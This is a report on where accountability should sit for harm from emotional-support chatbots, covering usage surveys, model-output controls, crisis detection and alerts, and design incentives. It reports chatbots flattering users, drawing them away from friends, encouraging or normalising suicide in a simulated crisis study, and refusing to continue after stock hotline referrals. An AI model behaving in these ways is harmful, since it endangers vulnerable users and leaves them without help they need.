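# Where accountability for harm from emotional-support chatbots should sit: model outputs, crisis responses, or design and incentives

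## Emotional support from chatbots and three places where accountability could attach

A chatbot is a program that answers typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. Most current chatbots run on a large language model, a statistical system trained on a large amount of text to predict which words are likely to come next. People use chatbots to write, search and code, and to talk about break-ups, grief, debt and loneliness. Emotional-support AI means any chatbot that people use for comfort, advice on personal troubles or company, whether or not its maker built it for that.

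Some of these users come to harm. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by JCOTS, the technology commission of Virginia's legislature, lists emotional dependence, delusional thinking and encouragement to self-harm among the harms that researchers have linked with chatbot use. It adds that there is little evidence so far that chatbot use causes these harms across the population. Accountability means having to answer for such a harm. A company could answer for a reply the model gave, the way the product handled an emergency, or the design decisions that shaped months of use.

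### How many people, and why

Published estimates of how many people use chatbots for emotional support or companionship range from 4% to about a third, mostly because surveys count different things. Some of the lower figures come from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. For Pew's *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026. About half used chatbots at all, and one in ten used them for emotional support or advice. Fewer, 4%, used them for companionship, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*. JCOTS gives a figure of 14%, apparently by adding the two, which is probably too high because the groups may overlap. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* reports that 20% of adults under 30 used chatbots for emotional support, compared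 with 2% of those 65 and over.

The figure is higher under a broader definition than Pew's. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University in the United States, found that 27% of adult internet users had turned to a chatbot for a social, emotional or personal purpose in the previous six months. Of that group, 66% had used one for amusement, the most common purpose, while 38% had asked for advice on personal matters and 32% had discussed their feelings. The last two shares equal roughly 10% and 9% of all adult internet users, which is close to Pew's figure.

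Other surveys cover only people who use AI. Gawel (2026) reported in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* that nearly a third of adults who use generative AI, and almost half of those in severe psychological distress, turn to it for help with their mental health. In *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support*, Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) cite estimates that 13 to 17 million US adults use it this way.

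The newest figures for younger people come from the polling firm Gallup, which surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice, as Gault (2026) reported in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*. Those who used it as a companion were lonelier, but Gallup could not tell whether lonely people seek out chatbots, chatbots make people lonelier, or something else explains both.

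Cost and access account for a good deal of this use, at least in the United States. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 US adults who already used general-purpose chatbots for support at least once a week; eight of them also kept a diary for four weeks. Participants described waiting lists of several months, insurance that lapsed with a job, and therapy they could not afford even at a discount. Others did not want to burden their friends, or felt judged by any human listener. Most began with work or school tasks and gradually moved on to personal matters, often without noticing, a pattern the paper calls relational drift. The sample is small and self-selected, so the study can illustrate how this happens but cannot estimate how often.

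Most people who use chatbots for emotional support say it helps. In the Elon survey, 77% said they often or sometimes felt better after a conversation, against 16% who felt worse. But 35% said the chatbot sometimes agreed with them too much, and 27% said it sometimes seemed to want to keep them talking.

### General-purpose chatbots and companion apps

Companies sell general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, for many tasks. Companion apps, such as Replika or Character.AI, offer an ongoing relationship with a character. Most emotional support happens outside companion apps, although they get much of the public attention. In the tables behind *The Rise of AI Companions*, Rainie and Husser (2026) report that 54% of the Elon group used ChatGPT more than any other chatbot, and 1% used Character.AI most. JCOTS cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that only 5% of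 people who used AI for emotional support had used a chatbot marketed for companionship.

A rule that covered only companion apps would therefore miss most of the use it was meant for, and JCOTS concluded that the distinction between companion apps and general-purpose chatbots has little value for policy. That may go too far, because companion apps could account for much of the danger despite their small share of use. In a study JCOTS cites of how chatbots respond to adolescents in a mental health emergency, general-purpose chatbots responded appropriately more than 80% of the time and companion apps 22.2% of the time.

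### The three layers

The *output layer* consists of a model's individual replies and the training and filters that control them. For example, a filter can check each draft reply and block any that encourages self-harm.

The *crisis-response layer* covers how the product detects acute danger and what it does next. Detection usually uses a classifier, a separate model that labels a message or conversation, for example as showing a risk of suicide. The product may then show a hotline number or alert a person. Among other things, the company controls the threshold, which is how high the classifier's estimate of risk must be before the product responds. A low threshold catches more people in danger but also interrupts more people who are not.

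The *design and incentive layer* covers the product features, training goals, metrics and revenue model that shape how people use a chatbot over time. It includes anthropomorphic cues (features that make a chatbot seem human, such as a name or an affectionate tone) and any company targets for engagement, meaning how often, how long and how regularly people use the product. One simple design choice is whether replies end with a question that invites another message.

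The three categories overlap. A hotline message is both a crisis response and a model output. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this is inaccurate or against the user's interests, appears in single replies but comes from how the company trained the model. One workable way to sort cases is by the evidence needed to reveal the fault. If one reply is enough, the fault is in the output. If an investigator needs to see the moment of danger and what the product did next, the fault is in the crisis response. If the fault shows only across many conversations, or in the company's records of what it measured and rewarded, it is in the design.

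### Three kinds of accountability

"Who is accountable?" can be a question about blame, about money or about rules, and each has its own standard of proof.

Moral responsibility concerns whether a company or the people in it deserve blame. It depends on what they knew or should have foreseen and what they could have done differently. They can deserve blame even when nobody files a claim or the harm is diffuse.

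Courts decide legal liability for damages one case at a time, after the harm has happened. An injured person or a bereaved family sues, and must usually prove that the company broke a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to others) or sold a defective product, and that this caused the injury.

Under a regulatory duty, the legislature sets the requirement in advance, and a regulator can penalise a company for breaching it even if nobody has proved an injury. JCOTS counted sixteen US states that had passed chatbot laws by the end of July 2026.

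If a product team knew that ending each reply with a question kept lonely people up at night, and left the feature in because usage rose, many people would blame the team, whatever happened to any particular user. A family would find it harder to win in court, because they would have to connect the feature to one person's injury amid everything else in that person's life. A harmful reply in a saved transcript is easier to show a judge. A regulator can readily check whether a company has a working crisis procedure, but a rule such as "do not encourage dependence" needs a definition before anyone can enforce it.

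Legislators also have more freedom than claimants when the science is unsettled. JCOTS conceded that the causal evidence was thin, but still recommended that Virginia legislate, and that it target design features rather than content, because the known cases were severe and public information about the products was lacking. A claimant who has to prove causation in a single case cannot rely on those reasons. One could therefore consistently blame a company for its design, sue it over a reply and regulate its crisis response.

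### An invented user over nine weeks

Ruth is a fictional user of a general-purpose chatbot. In week 1 she drafts work emails with it. By week 3 she talks to it every night, mostly about a quarrel with a colleague. By week 6 she has stopped seeing her friends. In week 9 she writes that she wants to die. The early weeks follow the drift that Vecchione and colleagues describe. Week 9 has no counterpart in their study, which excluded people in acute distress.

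The table sets out what the company could have noticed or changed at each point.

| | Output layer | Crisis-response layer | Design and incentive layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Week 1:** work emails | The replies are useful and harmless. | There is no danger to detect. | The company has already chosen a warm tone, memory across conversations and a closing question in each reply. |
| **Week 3:** every night | Each reply is kind. Someone reading several together might notice that none questions her side of the quarrel. | Nothing she writes is acute. | Usage logs show long sessions late at night. The product could drop the closing question or offer a stopping point. |
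| **Week 6:** no longer sees friends | If she mentions it, the model could encourage her to ring one of them, or could agree that they are tiring. | A suicide classifier probably stays silent. One trained to spot isolation or dependence might not. | Logs show more hours of use but not the missing friends. The company could limit long sessions or stop treating longer use as success. |
| **Week 9:** wants to die | The reply must not encourage her or give dangerous information. | The classifier should label the message, and the product should help her reach a person. | Little can change that night. Two months of habit affect how she takes the reply. |

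Weeks 3 and 6 are the difficult ones. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026), a viewpoint article led by a psychosis researcher at King's College London, argues that a person's mental health can decline seriously through compulsive use, lost sleep and withdrawal from other people, even if no single reply is overtly unsafe. A reviewer who graded the chatbot's replies to Ruth one at a time could pass all of them up to week 9. The layers also affect one another. Morrin notes that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has acknowledged that its safeguards are less reliable in long conversations, so a design that lengthens conversations can weaken the filters and training meant to protect Ruth at the end.

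Ruth's case looks clearer in hindsight than it would have at the time. In week 3 her logs resemble those of someone who finds a nightly talk helpful for a month and then loses interest. Intervening on that evidence would mean interrupting many people who are fine, and perhaps monitoring intimate conversations more closely. Some changes avoid this problem. For example, a company can remove the closing question for everyone without working out who is at risk. The story also doesn't establish that the chatbot caused Ruth's decline. She may have already been growing depressed, and dropped her friends and taken up the chatbot because of it. Gallup faced the same ambiguity with loneliness.

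By week 9 the danger is explicit, and only the reply and the crisis response can still do much about it that night, but what they should do is disputed. Kaveladze and colleagues, several of whom worked at Microsoft, which sells its own chatbot, object to products that answer such a message with a stock hotline referral and then refuse to continue the conversation. They attribute that design to fear of liability and warn that it may fail people who have nobody else to turn to.

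The wider disagreement is over which part of those nine weeks a company should answer for. Vecchione and colleagues place accountability with the design and incentives present from week 1, rather than with the replies or the crisis response. The opposing argument is that companies can be held to account more reliably for a harmful reply or a mishandled emergency, because those faults are visible and someone can test or prove them.

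## Controlling what the model says

Companies control a chatbot's replies by writing rules, training the model to follow them, and running filters while people use the product. The argument for holding companies accountable for what the chatbot says depends on this control, and therefore on how well each step works.

### From written rules to a finished reply

OpenAI sets general rules for model behaviour in its Model Spec and adds detailed guides to good and bad replies in sensitive conversations. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), more than 170 clinicians contributed to this work, for example by writing ideal replies or rating replies from different models. OpenAI also made some existing rules more explicit. Under these rules, ChatGPT should support users' relationships with other people, avoid affirming unfounded beliefs that may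 stem from mental distress, and notice indirect signs of suicide risk.

Companies apply these rules mainly through training. After a model has learned to predict text, the company trains it further, often on pairs of replies in which a person or another model has marked one as better. This makes replies like the preferred one more likely, but never certain, so a well-trained model can still break a rule. Training also reinforces the raters' preferences, so the model can become sycophantic if they favor agreement.

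Models can be trained to give a limited answer instead of a flat refusal. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes a method called safe completions, which trains the model to help as much as it can within safety limits. The model might give a general answer and leave out the dangerous detail.

Classifiers can check both the user's message and the draft reply before the user sees it. Both checks are useful because a reply can be dangerous even when the question looks ordinary, or good even when the message is frightening. OpenAI blocks replies that its classifiers identify as contrary to the model's safety training, with stronger protections for minors and logged-out users. It acknowledged that some replies that should have been blocked got through, usually because the classifier underestimated how serious the content was.

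Once a classifier flags something, the product can refuse, give a safer reply, or pass the message to a different model. ChatGPT has used the last option since at least September 2025. Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, said the system may switch models when a conversation becomes emotional (quoted in Willison, 2025). Each switch applies to a single message, and ChatGPT names the active model if asked.

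A newer safeguard deals with warning signs spread over several conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that a separate model writes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. OpenAI reported that safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases that spanned several conversations, and by 50% in long single conversations. It gave no starting rates, so the second figure could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

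### How testers score a reply

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging a reply, such as whether it acknowledges the danger or encourages the user to contact someone. Testers write prompts, or have a second model play the user, and then mark the chatbot's replies against the rubric. Clinicians can do the marking, but they are slow and expensive, so large tests tend to use another language model instead.

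Both model judges and human experts are imperfect at rating chatbot replies. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, used a model to score 48,540 simulated conversations on many aspects of wellbeing. When human experts reviewed a sample, their majority rating matched the model's in 83.3% of cases. In OpenAI's reviews of mental health replies, clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. These figures suggest that a difference of a few points between two chatbots may reflect the scoring more than the replies. They don't show that a model judges better than a clinician, because the material differed.

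### Six products in a simulated crisis

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, October 2026) compares companion apps and general-purpose chatbots under the same conditions. Most of the researchers work for Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency. They tested the public version of each product, so the results reflect whatever filters and instructions the company had added to the model.

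The researchers tested six products in eight configurations, because they tried Character.AI with three characters. A language model played six invented users, from a 13-year-old girl to a 68-year-old widow, all in Singapore. Each user appeared in an ideation stage, with thoughts of suicide but no specific plan, and in a planning stage, with an explicit plan. The researchers ran ten 20-turn conversations for every combination of configuration, user and stage, for a total of 960.

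The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, labelled how serious each user message was and whether the chatbot recognised the risk. It also checked each reply for seven protective behaviours and nine harmful ones, including validating harmful beliefs and displacing human contact. A reply could receive several flags. The table shows the share of conversations with at least five harmful flags.

| Product | Type | Conversations with five or more harmful flags |
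|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | Companion app | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | Companion app | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | Companion app | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | General-purpose | 82.5% |
| Replika | Companion app | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General-purpose | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | General-purpose | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | General-purpose | 10.0% |

Companion apps averaged 15.1 flags for harm per conversation, and general-purpose chatbots averaged 5.0. Grok was the exception among the general-purpose chatbots. Its rate rose from 65% at ideation to 100% at the more dangerous planning stage, while GPT-5.5's fell from 23.3% to 10%. Even the two safest products received at least one flag in nearly half of their conversations.

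Detecting the danger did not guarantee a safe reply. Grok detected the risk in 85% of conversations but still performed badly. At the planning stage, 70.8% of companion-app conversations included at least one reply that glorified or normalised suicide, encouraged the user to act, or gave harmful information. In one of them, Character.AI's content filter activated only at turn 18, after a long discussion of a plan. The conversation resumed on the next turn, and the user never received a crisis referral.

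The harm from the three Character.AI characters seems to have a shared cause, so the fault may not lie mainly with whoever wrote each character, who on that platform is often a user. At the ideation stage, the Bully often shamed the user and the Best Friend almost never did. But at the planning stage, the Best Friend received slightly more harmful flags per conversation than the Bully (21.2 against 19.7). The character seems to have changed the type of harm more than the amount. Liao and colleagues note that their data cannot show whether the shared cause is the training, the app's instructions to the model, or another part of the product.

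The study has some weaknesses. Its only judge was an OpenAI model, and one of the products it judged was OpenAI's. Six experts reviewed the rubric's definitions but did not check the labels the judge gave to actual replies. Two of the six disagreed with the definition of "substituting professional care", the behaviour that increased most in companion apps between the two stages, although the researchers later revised the rubric. The scoring of recognition was also lenient, since a chatbot that recognised only two of ten dangerous messages would still count as having "partially recognised" the risk.

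These problems could easily account for the gap between GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, but they are unlikely to explain the one between 10% and 92.5%. The figures are for the products as they were between May and July 2026, and OpenAI has since released newer models.

### Earlier tests

Many earlier tests used single questions. In 2025, Ryan McBain and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, asked 13 clinicians to rate the risk of 30 questions about suicide, then put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. ChatGPT and Claude always gave direct answers to questions in the lowest risk category and never to those in the highest. For questions in between, their responses did not reliably match the clinicians' ratings. Gemini was more cautious and often declined to answer even factual questions about suicide statistics.

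In 2025, Jared Moore and colleagues tested whether models could safely replace a therapist. The models expressed more stigma towards people with schizophrenia or alcohol dependence than towards people with depression. They also gave unsafe replies to some messages that implied suicidal thoughts or delusions. In *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis*, an article from the maker of a wellbeing app, Moen (2026) gives an example in which a user mentioned losing a job, then asked a factual question whose answer could help with a suicide plan, and GPT-4o answered it. A filter that searched for words about suicide would have missed that message because it contained none.

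In a later Stanford policy brief, *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support*, Moore and three co-authors concluded from tens of thousands of tests that chatbots do not reliably respond appropriately to people in crisis.

In August 2026 the research organisation Transluce reported that newer AI models respond much better to users in clear crisis, but still sometimes struggle with role-play and creative writing about suicide. It tested 77 versions of AI systems released since May 2024 in more than 50,000 simulated conversations. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised information about real use to make the simulations more realistic.

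### OpenAI's own figures

In October 2025 OpenAI published before-and-after results for an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model. An automated grader measured how often replies in difficult conversations complied with OpenAI's guides. Clinicians separately compared the updated model with the older GPT-4o.

| Type of conversation | Compliance before update | Compliance after update | Reduction in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians |
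|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% | 97% | 42% |

OpenAI chose these conversations because models tend to fail on them, so 91% does not mean ChatGPT mishandles 9% of ordinary conversations about suicide. The company also wrote the standard it measured itself against.

The clinicians found less improvement than the automated grader measured. The share of replies the grader marked non-compliant fell by 61% for suicide and self-harm, 89% for psychosis and mania, and 94% for emotional reliance. Part of the difference may come from the different comparison model and test conversations. But OpenAI used the same guides to train the model and to track its performance, so training may also have improved the model's compliance with the guides more than it improved the replies in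 clinicians' judgment.

In August, OpenAI admitted that "parts of the model’s safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but give an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules many messages later. One plausible reason is that a model bases each reply on the whole conversation, and a long history can outweigh what it learned in training. In October, OpenAI reported that its latest models were over 95% reliable in a new set of difficult long conversations.

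That progress has been uneven. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card (a safety report that accompanies a model's release), covers an August 2026 update to ChatGPT. On the standard self-harm test, 93.4% of the new main model's replies stayed within policy, about the same as before. In long simulated conversations with a user designed to provoke mistakes, the figure fell from 96.7% to 90.1%, so the share of replies breaking policy tripled. OpenAI tested the model without its outer filters, and saw no increase in undesirable replies when it tried the model with real users. It released the update and said it would investigate the discrepancy.

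The 2025 and 2026 figures are not comparable. The 2025 test measured whether replies complied with OpenAI's guides, while the 2026 test measured only whether they avoided prohibited content, which a useless reply can also do.

In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that the company's next model matched or beat GPT-5.6 on every safety test. The model improved significantly in conversations about self-harm where the danger was clear only from the wider context.

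### Why hold companies to account for replies

The strongest practical reason to hold companies accountable for model outputs is that a chat usually leaves a written record of what the model wrote. The company chose the rules, training and filters behind those replies. Users can push a model towards bad replies, but the Character.AI results suggest that a user-written character does not fully excuse the company.

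Replies are also easy to test before release. Since October 2025, OpenAI has included emotional reliance and non-suicidal emergencies in its standard safety tests for new models. Outsiders can test replies too. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* used more than 4,000 prompts to test ChatGPT before and after OpenAI launched a version for teenagers in August 2026. The teen version still refused explicit sexual role-play, but other protections failed and some had got worse. The institute rated the product an "unacceptable risk", although the new model scored 98.7% on a difficult self-harm test for under-18s, according to OpenAI's own system card that month.

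Testing cannot rule out rare failures. A model that fails in 1% of dangerous conversations has about a 5% chance of completing 300 test conversations of that kind without a failure. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than one billion, so if that share still holds, at least 1.5 million people a week have such conversations. A 1% failure rate would affect at least 15,000 of them.

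Companies can also fix replies quickly. Between its May and June 2026 updates, ChatGPT's score in the simulated long conversations about self-harm rose from 85.2% to 96.7%. A company that can do this in about a month has little excuse for leaving a known fault unfixed. But the August model lost more than half of that gain, so a fix in one version may not carry over to the next.

### The limits of controlling replies

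Acceptable replies can add up to a harmful pattern, as in Ruth's early weeks. Testers can partly address this by assessing whole conversations instead of single replies. Liao and colleagues found such a pattern in GPT-5.5, one of the safer products. Most of its flags at the ideation stage were for displacing human contact, which is easier to see over 20 turns than in one reply. OpenAI also tests for emotional reliance in simulated conversations. But 20 turns might take Ruth a single evening, and her decline took nine weeks. Simulated conversations can show that a chatbot tends to draw people away from their friends, but they can't show whether a particular user has stopped seeing friends.

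Passing a test also doesn't show that users fare better, because the rubrics measure what the chatbot wrote to a simulated user and not its effect on real people. Evidence about real users is scarce. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes an August 2026 review in *npj Digital Medicine* of 119 papers on the mental health harms of chatbots. The reviewers identified 22 types of harm, but found it unclear how often sycophancy, bias and false statements occur and how they affect users. A company could therefore meet every target for its chatbot's replies without anyone knowing whether fewer people came to harm.

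Finally, strict filters block useful conversations. Someone may want to talk about a brother's suicide, write a novel about suicide, or admit to a passing thought they would never act on. Because real danger is rare, even an accurate filter will mostly flag people like these. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, or 500 in every million. A filter that caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would flag 450 messages correctly and almost 10,000 incorrectly, about 22 false alarms for each correct flag.

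False alarms do little harm if the product only replies more carefully, but if it refuses to continue, thousands of people lose a conversation they may have needed. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra both handles harmful requests more safely and refuses fewer harmless ones, so better training can reduce the conflict between these aims. A rule that penalised only dangerous replies would still give companies a reason to make their products refuse too often, including when a user is in danger and a refusal could do harm.

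## Detecting a crisis and referring the user to help

When a user is in danger, even a careful reply leaves them alone with a chatbot, so many products also look for signs of a crisis and refer the user to a person who can help. This takes several steps, and if any of them fails, the user may not get help.

### From a warning sign to a person

A user may write that they want to die, or only hint at it over several evenings. A classifier estimates the risk, and the product acts if the estimate passes the company's threshold. Each company decides what counts as a warning sign. The suicide and self-harm protocol from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, describes a system that also detects fiction centred on suicide and people asking how to help someone else.

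A flag can change the model's next reply, and it usually brings up a crisis referral. Claude's referral appears in a banner that the detection system controls separately from the model. According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, the banner offers local helplines and a tool for writing a safety plan, which is a short personal list of warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact. Anthropic does not pass the conversation to the helplines. After the banner appears, it does not return for about two hours, so a user who dismisses it and gets worse in that time depends on what the model writes. In tests by Common Sense Media (2026), a US non-profit that rates technology for families, Claude offered crisis resources and held firm when testers pushed back or tried to change the subject.

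Some products also alert another person. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and parents who link their account to a teenager's can receive alerts. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional version for adults. The user nominates one adult, who must accept the invitation within a week. If the system later detects a serious concern, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to contact them first. Trained reviewers then review the case, ideally within an hour, and decide whether to send an alert. The alert gives the general reason for concern but not what the user wrote.

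This only works if the user has set it up. In *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis*, Chatterjee (2026) reported that the setup may be difficult for someone already in crisis. Others have nobody to nominate. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 US adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support. Of these, 40.1% said they had no one they trusted to talk to.

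NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) is about a 29-year-old woman who died after telling ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts. She had not told her parents, her therapist or her best friend. Her case is a strong argument for alerts, because people close to her could have acted. But someone who hides their thoughts from the people around them may also choose not to nominate any of them to receive an alert.

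In July, Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) announced alerts for parents who use Instagram's supervision tools in the US, the UK, Australia and Canada, with the rest of the world due to follow by the end of the year. A person reviews every conversation the system flags, and if the teenager's intent is unclear, Meta alerts the parent.

The table compares what the three companies have described publicly.

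| | ChatGPT | Meta AI | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Crisis referral** | Local helplines | Helplines, and for teenagers a suggestion to contact a trusted adult | Banner with local helplines and a safety plan |
| **Alert to someone the user knows** | A linked parent, or an adult whom the user has nominated | A supervising parent | None in its published protocol; users must be 18 or over |
| **Human review** | Before any alert to a trusted contact | Before any alert to a parent | Procedures for concerns that reach Anthropic in other ways, such as user reports |
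| **Emergency services** | ChatGPT encourages the user to call; Trusted Contact notifies only the nominated adult | Meta was building a way to contact them, for adults and teenagers, in July 2026 | Anthropic advises the user to call |

### Why most flags are wrong

OpenAI's estimates from October 2025 still appear to be the latest public figures for how common these conversations are. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The groups overlap, and OpenAI warned that the figures could change substantially as its methods improve.

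As with filters on replies, most of a crisis detector's flags will be wrong. Suppose that one million people use a chatbot in a week and 1,500 of them (0.15%) are at risk. A detector with a sensitivity of 95% would flag 95% of those at risk, or 1,425 people. If its specificity is 99%, it would also wrongly flag 1% of the other 998,500 people, or 9,985. Only about one flag in eight would be correct. For psychosis and mania, which occur at a rate of 0.07%, the same detector would be right about one time in sixteen.

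OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its estimates that it has to accept some false alarms to find a useful share of the dangerous conversations.

A company can raise the threshold or have people check the flags. The table shows both, again for one million users. All the accuracy rates are assumptions.

| Method | At risk and flagged | At risk and missed | Not at risk but flagged | Flags that are correct |
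|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity | 1,425 | 75 | 9,985 | 12% |
| Higher threshold: 60% sensitivity, 99.9% specificity | 900 | 600 | about 1,000 | 47% |
| First detector, then reviewers who confirm 90% of correct flags and 5% of wrong ones | about 1,280 | about 220 | about 500 | 72% |

Human review works best here, but it is slow and expensive. With a billion weekly users, the first detector would produce 11.4 million flags a week. At five minutes each, checking them would take about 24,000 full-time reviewers, and each wrong flag would mean a stranger reading someone's private conversation. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to review. That group may not be the one that handles Trusted Contact, which covers only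 people who signed up, but any wider alert system would face the same problem.

How much the false alarms matter depends on what the product does next. One correct flag in eight is good enough for showing a hotline message, because anyone who doesn't need it can close it. Anthropic writes that it would rather offer support unnecessarily than miss someone. The main risk is that people see the message so often that they stop reading it. If errors were random, a 1% weekly error rate would give about two users in five at least one unnecessary message a year. But the errors would probably affect the same people repeatedly, such as crime writers, nurses and the recently bereaved.

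The same accuracy would be unacceptable for police alerts, because seven out of eight visits would go to someone who had shown no explicit sign of planning suicide. A visit can frighten people or lead to a hospital stay against their will, and Varadarajan and colleagues note that fear of both already keeps some people from seeking care. The detector could wrongly flag only about one in 6,300 people not at risk if nine in ten visits were to be justified and no more people missed.

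Even with human review, the third method would produce about 500,000 wrong alerts a week at ChatGPT's size. Meta reported just over 19,000 referrals to emergency services in all of 2025, all from posts on Facebook and Instagram. A company that calls the police therefore needs a much narrower trigger, such as clear evidence that someone is in immediate danger, and so will miss many people who are at risk.

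Alerts to parents fall between these two. A false alarm may upset a family for an evening, or do more harm if home is part of the teenager's problem. Teenagers who know their parents may hear about a conversation may stop confiding in the chatbot, and some will not confide in anyone else. Meta alerts parents in ambiguous cases, accepting more false alarms in order to miss fewer warnings. It acknowledges this tradeoff and calls its choice the right starting point.

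### A test of ChatGPT for Teens

Low base rates can lead a detector to flag too many people, but a detector can also miss a teenager who is explicit. Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute found that after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, ChatGPT missed more than a quarter of the crisis referrals that the institute's testers considered necessary. ChatGPT also fell short of the institute's 95% standard on three of the five most severe harms.

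The alerts to parents also failed. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no alert arrived. Fried (2026) reported in *Not safe for kids* that some of these conversations lasted up to an hour. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. The institute inferred that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. It gave an "unacceptable risk" rating and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until the chatbot was safe for them.

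Fried reported that OpenAI disputed the findings, saying much of the testing took place before the parent and teen accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) quotes the company as calling the findings "inaccurate" for this reason. On missed referrals, OpenAI said its own larger data showed an increase in hotline information shown to users under 18.

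OpenAI's explanation for the missing alerts is plausible, but older accounts would produce alerts and new ones would not whether the cause was a delay in linking or a need for accumulated history. To tell the two apart, someone would have to test accounts that finished linking a few days earlier and had no earlier sensitive conversations. Even if OpenAI is right, a parent who links the accounts because of an immediate worry may not get an alert that night.

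The company's answer on referrals is weaker. Referrals appear in the chat, so a delay in linking to a parent's account should not affect them. A rise in hotline messages also doesn't show what share of the teenagers who needed a hotline message received one. Common Sense Media takes money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it tests, so it has no obvious reason to be harsh on ChatGPT, though an advocacy group may have other reasons to set strict standards.

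A teenager also has to be in the teen version of ChatGPT. The institute's testers registered some accounts as adults, and ChatGPT never moved these to the teen version, even after testers told it they were 13. OpenAI told Fried that it deliberately uses several signals to estimate age, which can take up to two weeks, and that it applies some extra protections in the meantime.

### Whether referrals lead to help

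Showing a hotline number is useful only if it makes someone more likely to get help. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that hotlines reduce the immediate risk for people who contact them, and evidence that showing the number in a search engine leads few people to do so. The reduction in risk was found among people who chose to call, so it may not apply to someone who is shown the number and dismisses it.

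Ajmani and colleagues also collected written accounts from 53 US adults who had turned to AI during a mental health crisis, and interviewed 16 clinicians and advocates. Twenty-eight of the 53 had never tried a helpline, and only three of the other 25 said they would often or always use one in a crisis. About a third turned to AI because they feared being judged, and about a third had no friend or professional available at the time. One respondent wrote that ChatGPT "took the least amount of effort".

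The experts thought that contact with other people was essential in a crisis, and the researchers concluded that a chatbot should make the user more ready to seek it. Some respondents contacted someone after talking to the AI, and 79% were satisfied with the conversation. But the researchers recruited through a mental health charity and accepted only people who had used AI in a crisis, so the sample may leave out people who had a bad experience and gave up on AI.

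Varadarajan and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on referrals. About half of their 202 participants had had suicidal thoughts in the past year, and 71.3% were in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both. A chatbot had suggested professional or crisis support to 89.1% of them, and nearly all of these people approved. But the researchers detected no link between that suggestion and contacting a professional (odds ratio 1.09, where 1 means no association; 95% confidence interval 0.66 to 1.86). They also found no link between the suggestion and contacting a trusted person or delaying action on an urge to self-harm.

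Suggesting a friend, relative or peer was associated with twice the odds of contacting a trusted person (interval 1.34 to 3.49). It was also more strongly associated with contacting a professional than the professional referral was.

These results don't show that referrals are useless. The interval includes both a worthwhile benefit and a harmful effect, and participants were recalling up to a year of conversations. The result for friends may partly reflect reverse causation, because people who have someone to call are more likely to mention that person, and the chatbot may then suggest them. Companies could test referrals cheaply by varying the wording and counting how many users open the helpline link, since showing the link every time is weak evidence of help if nobody opens it.

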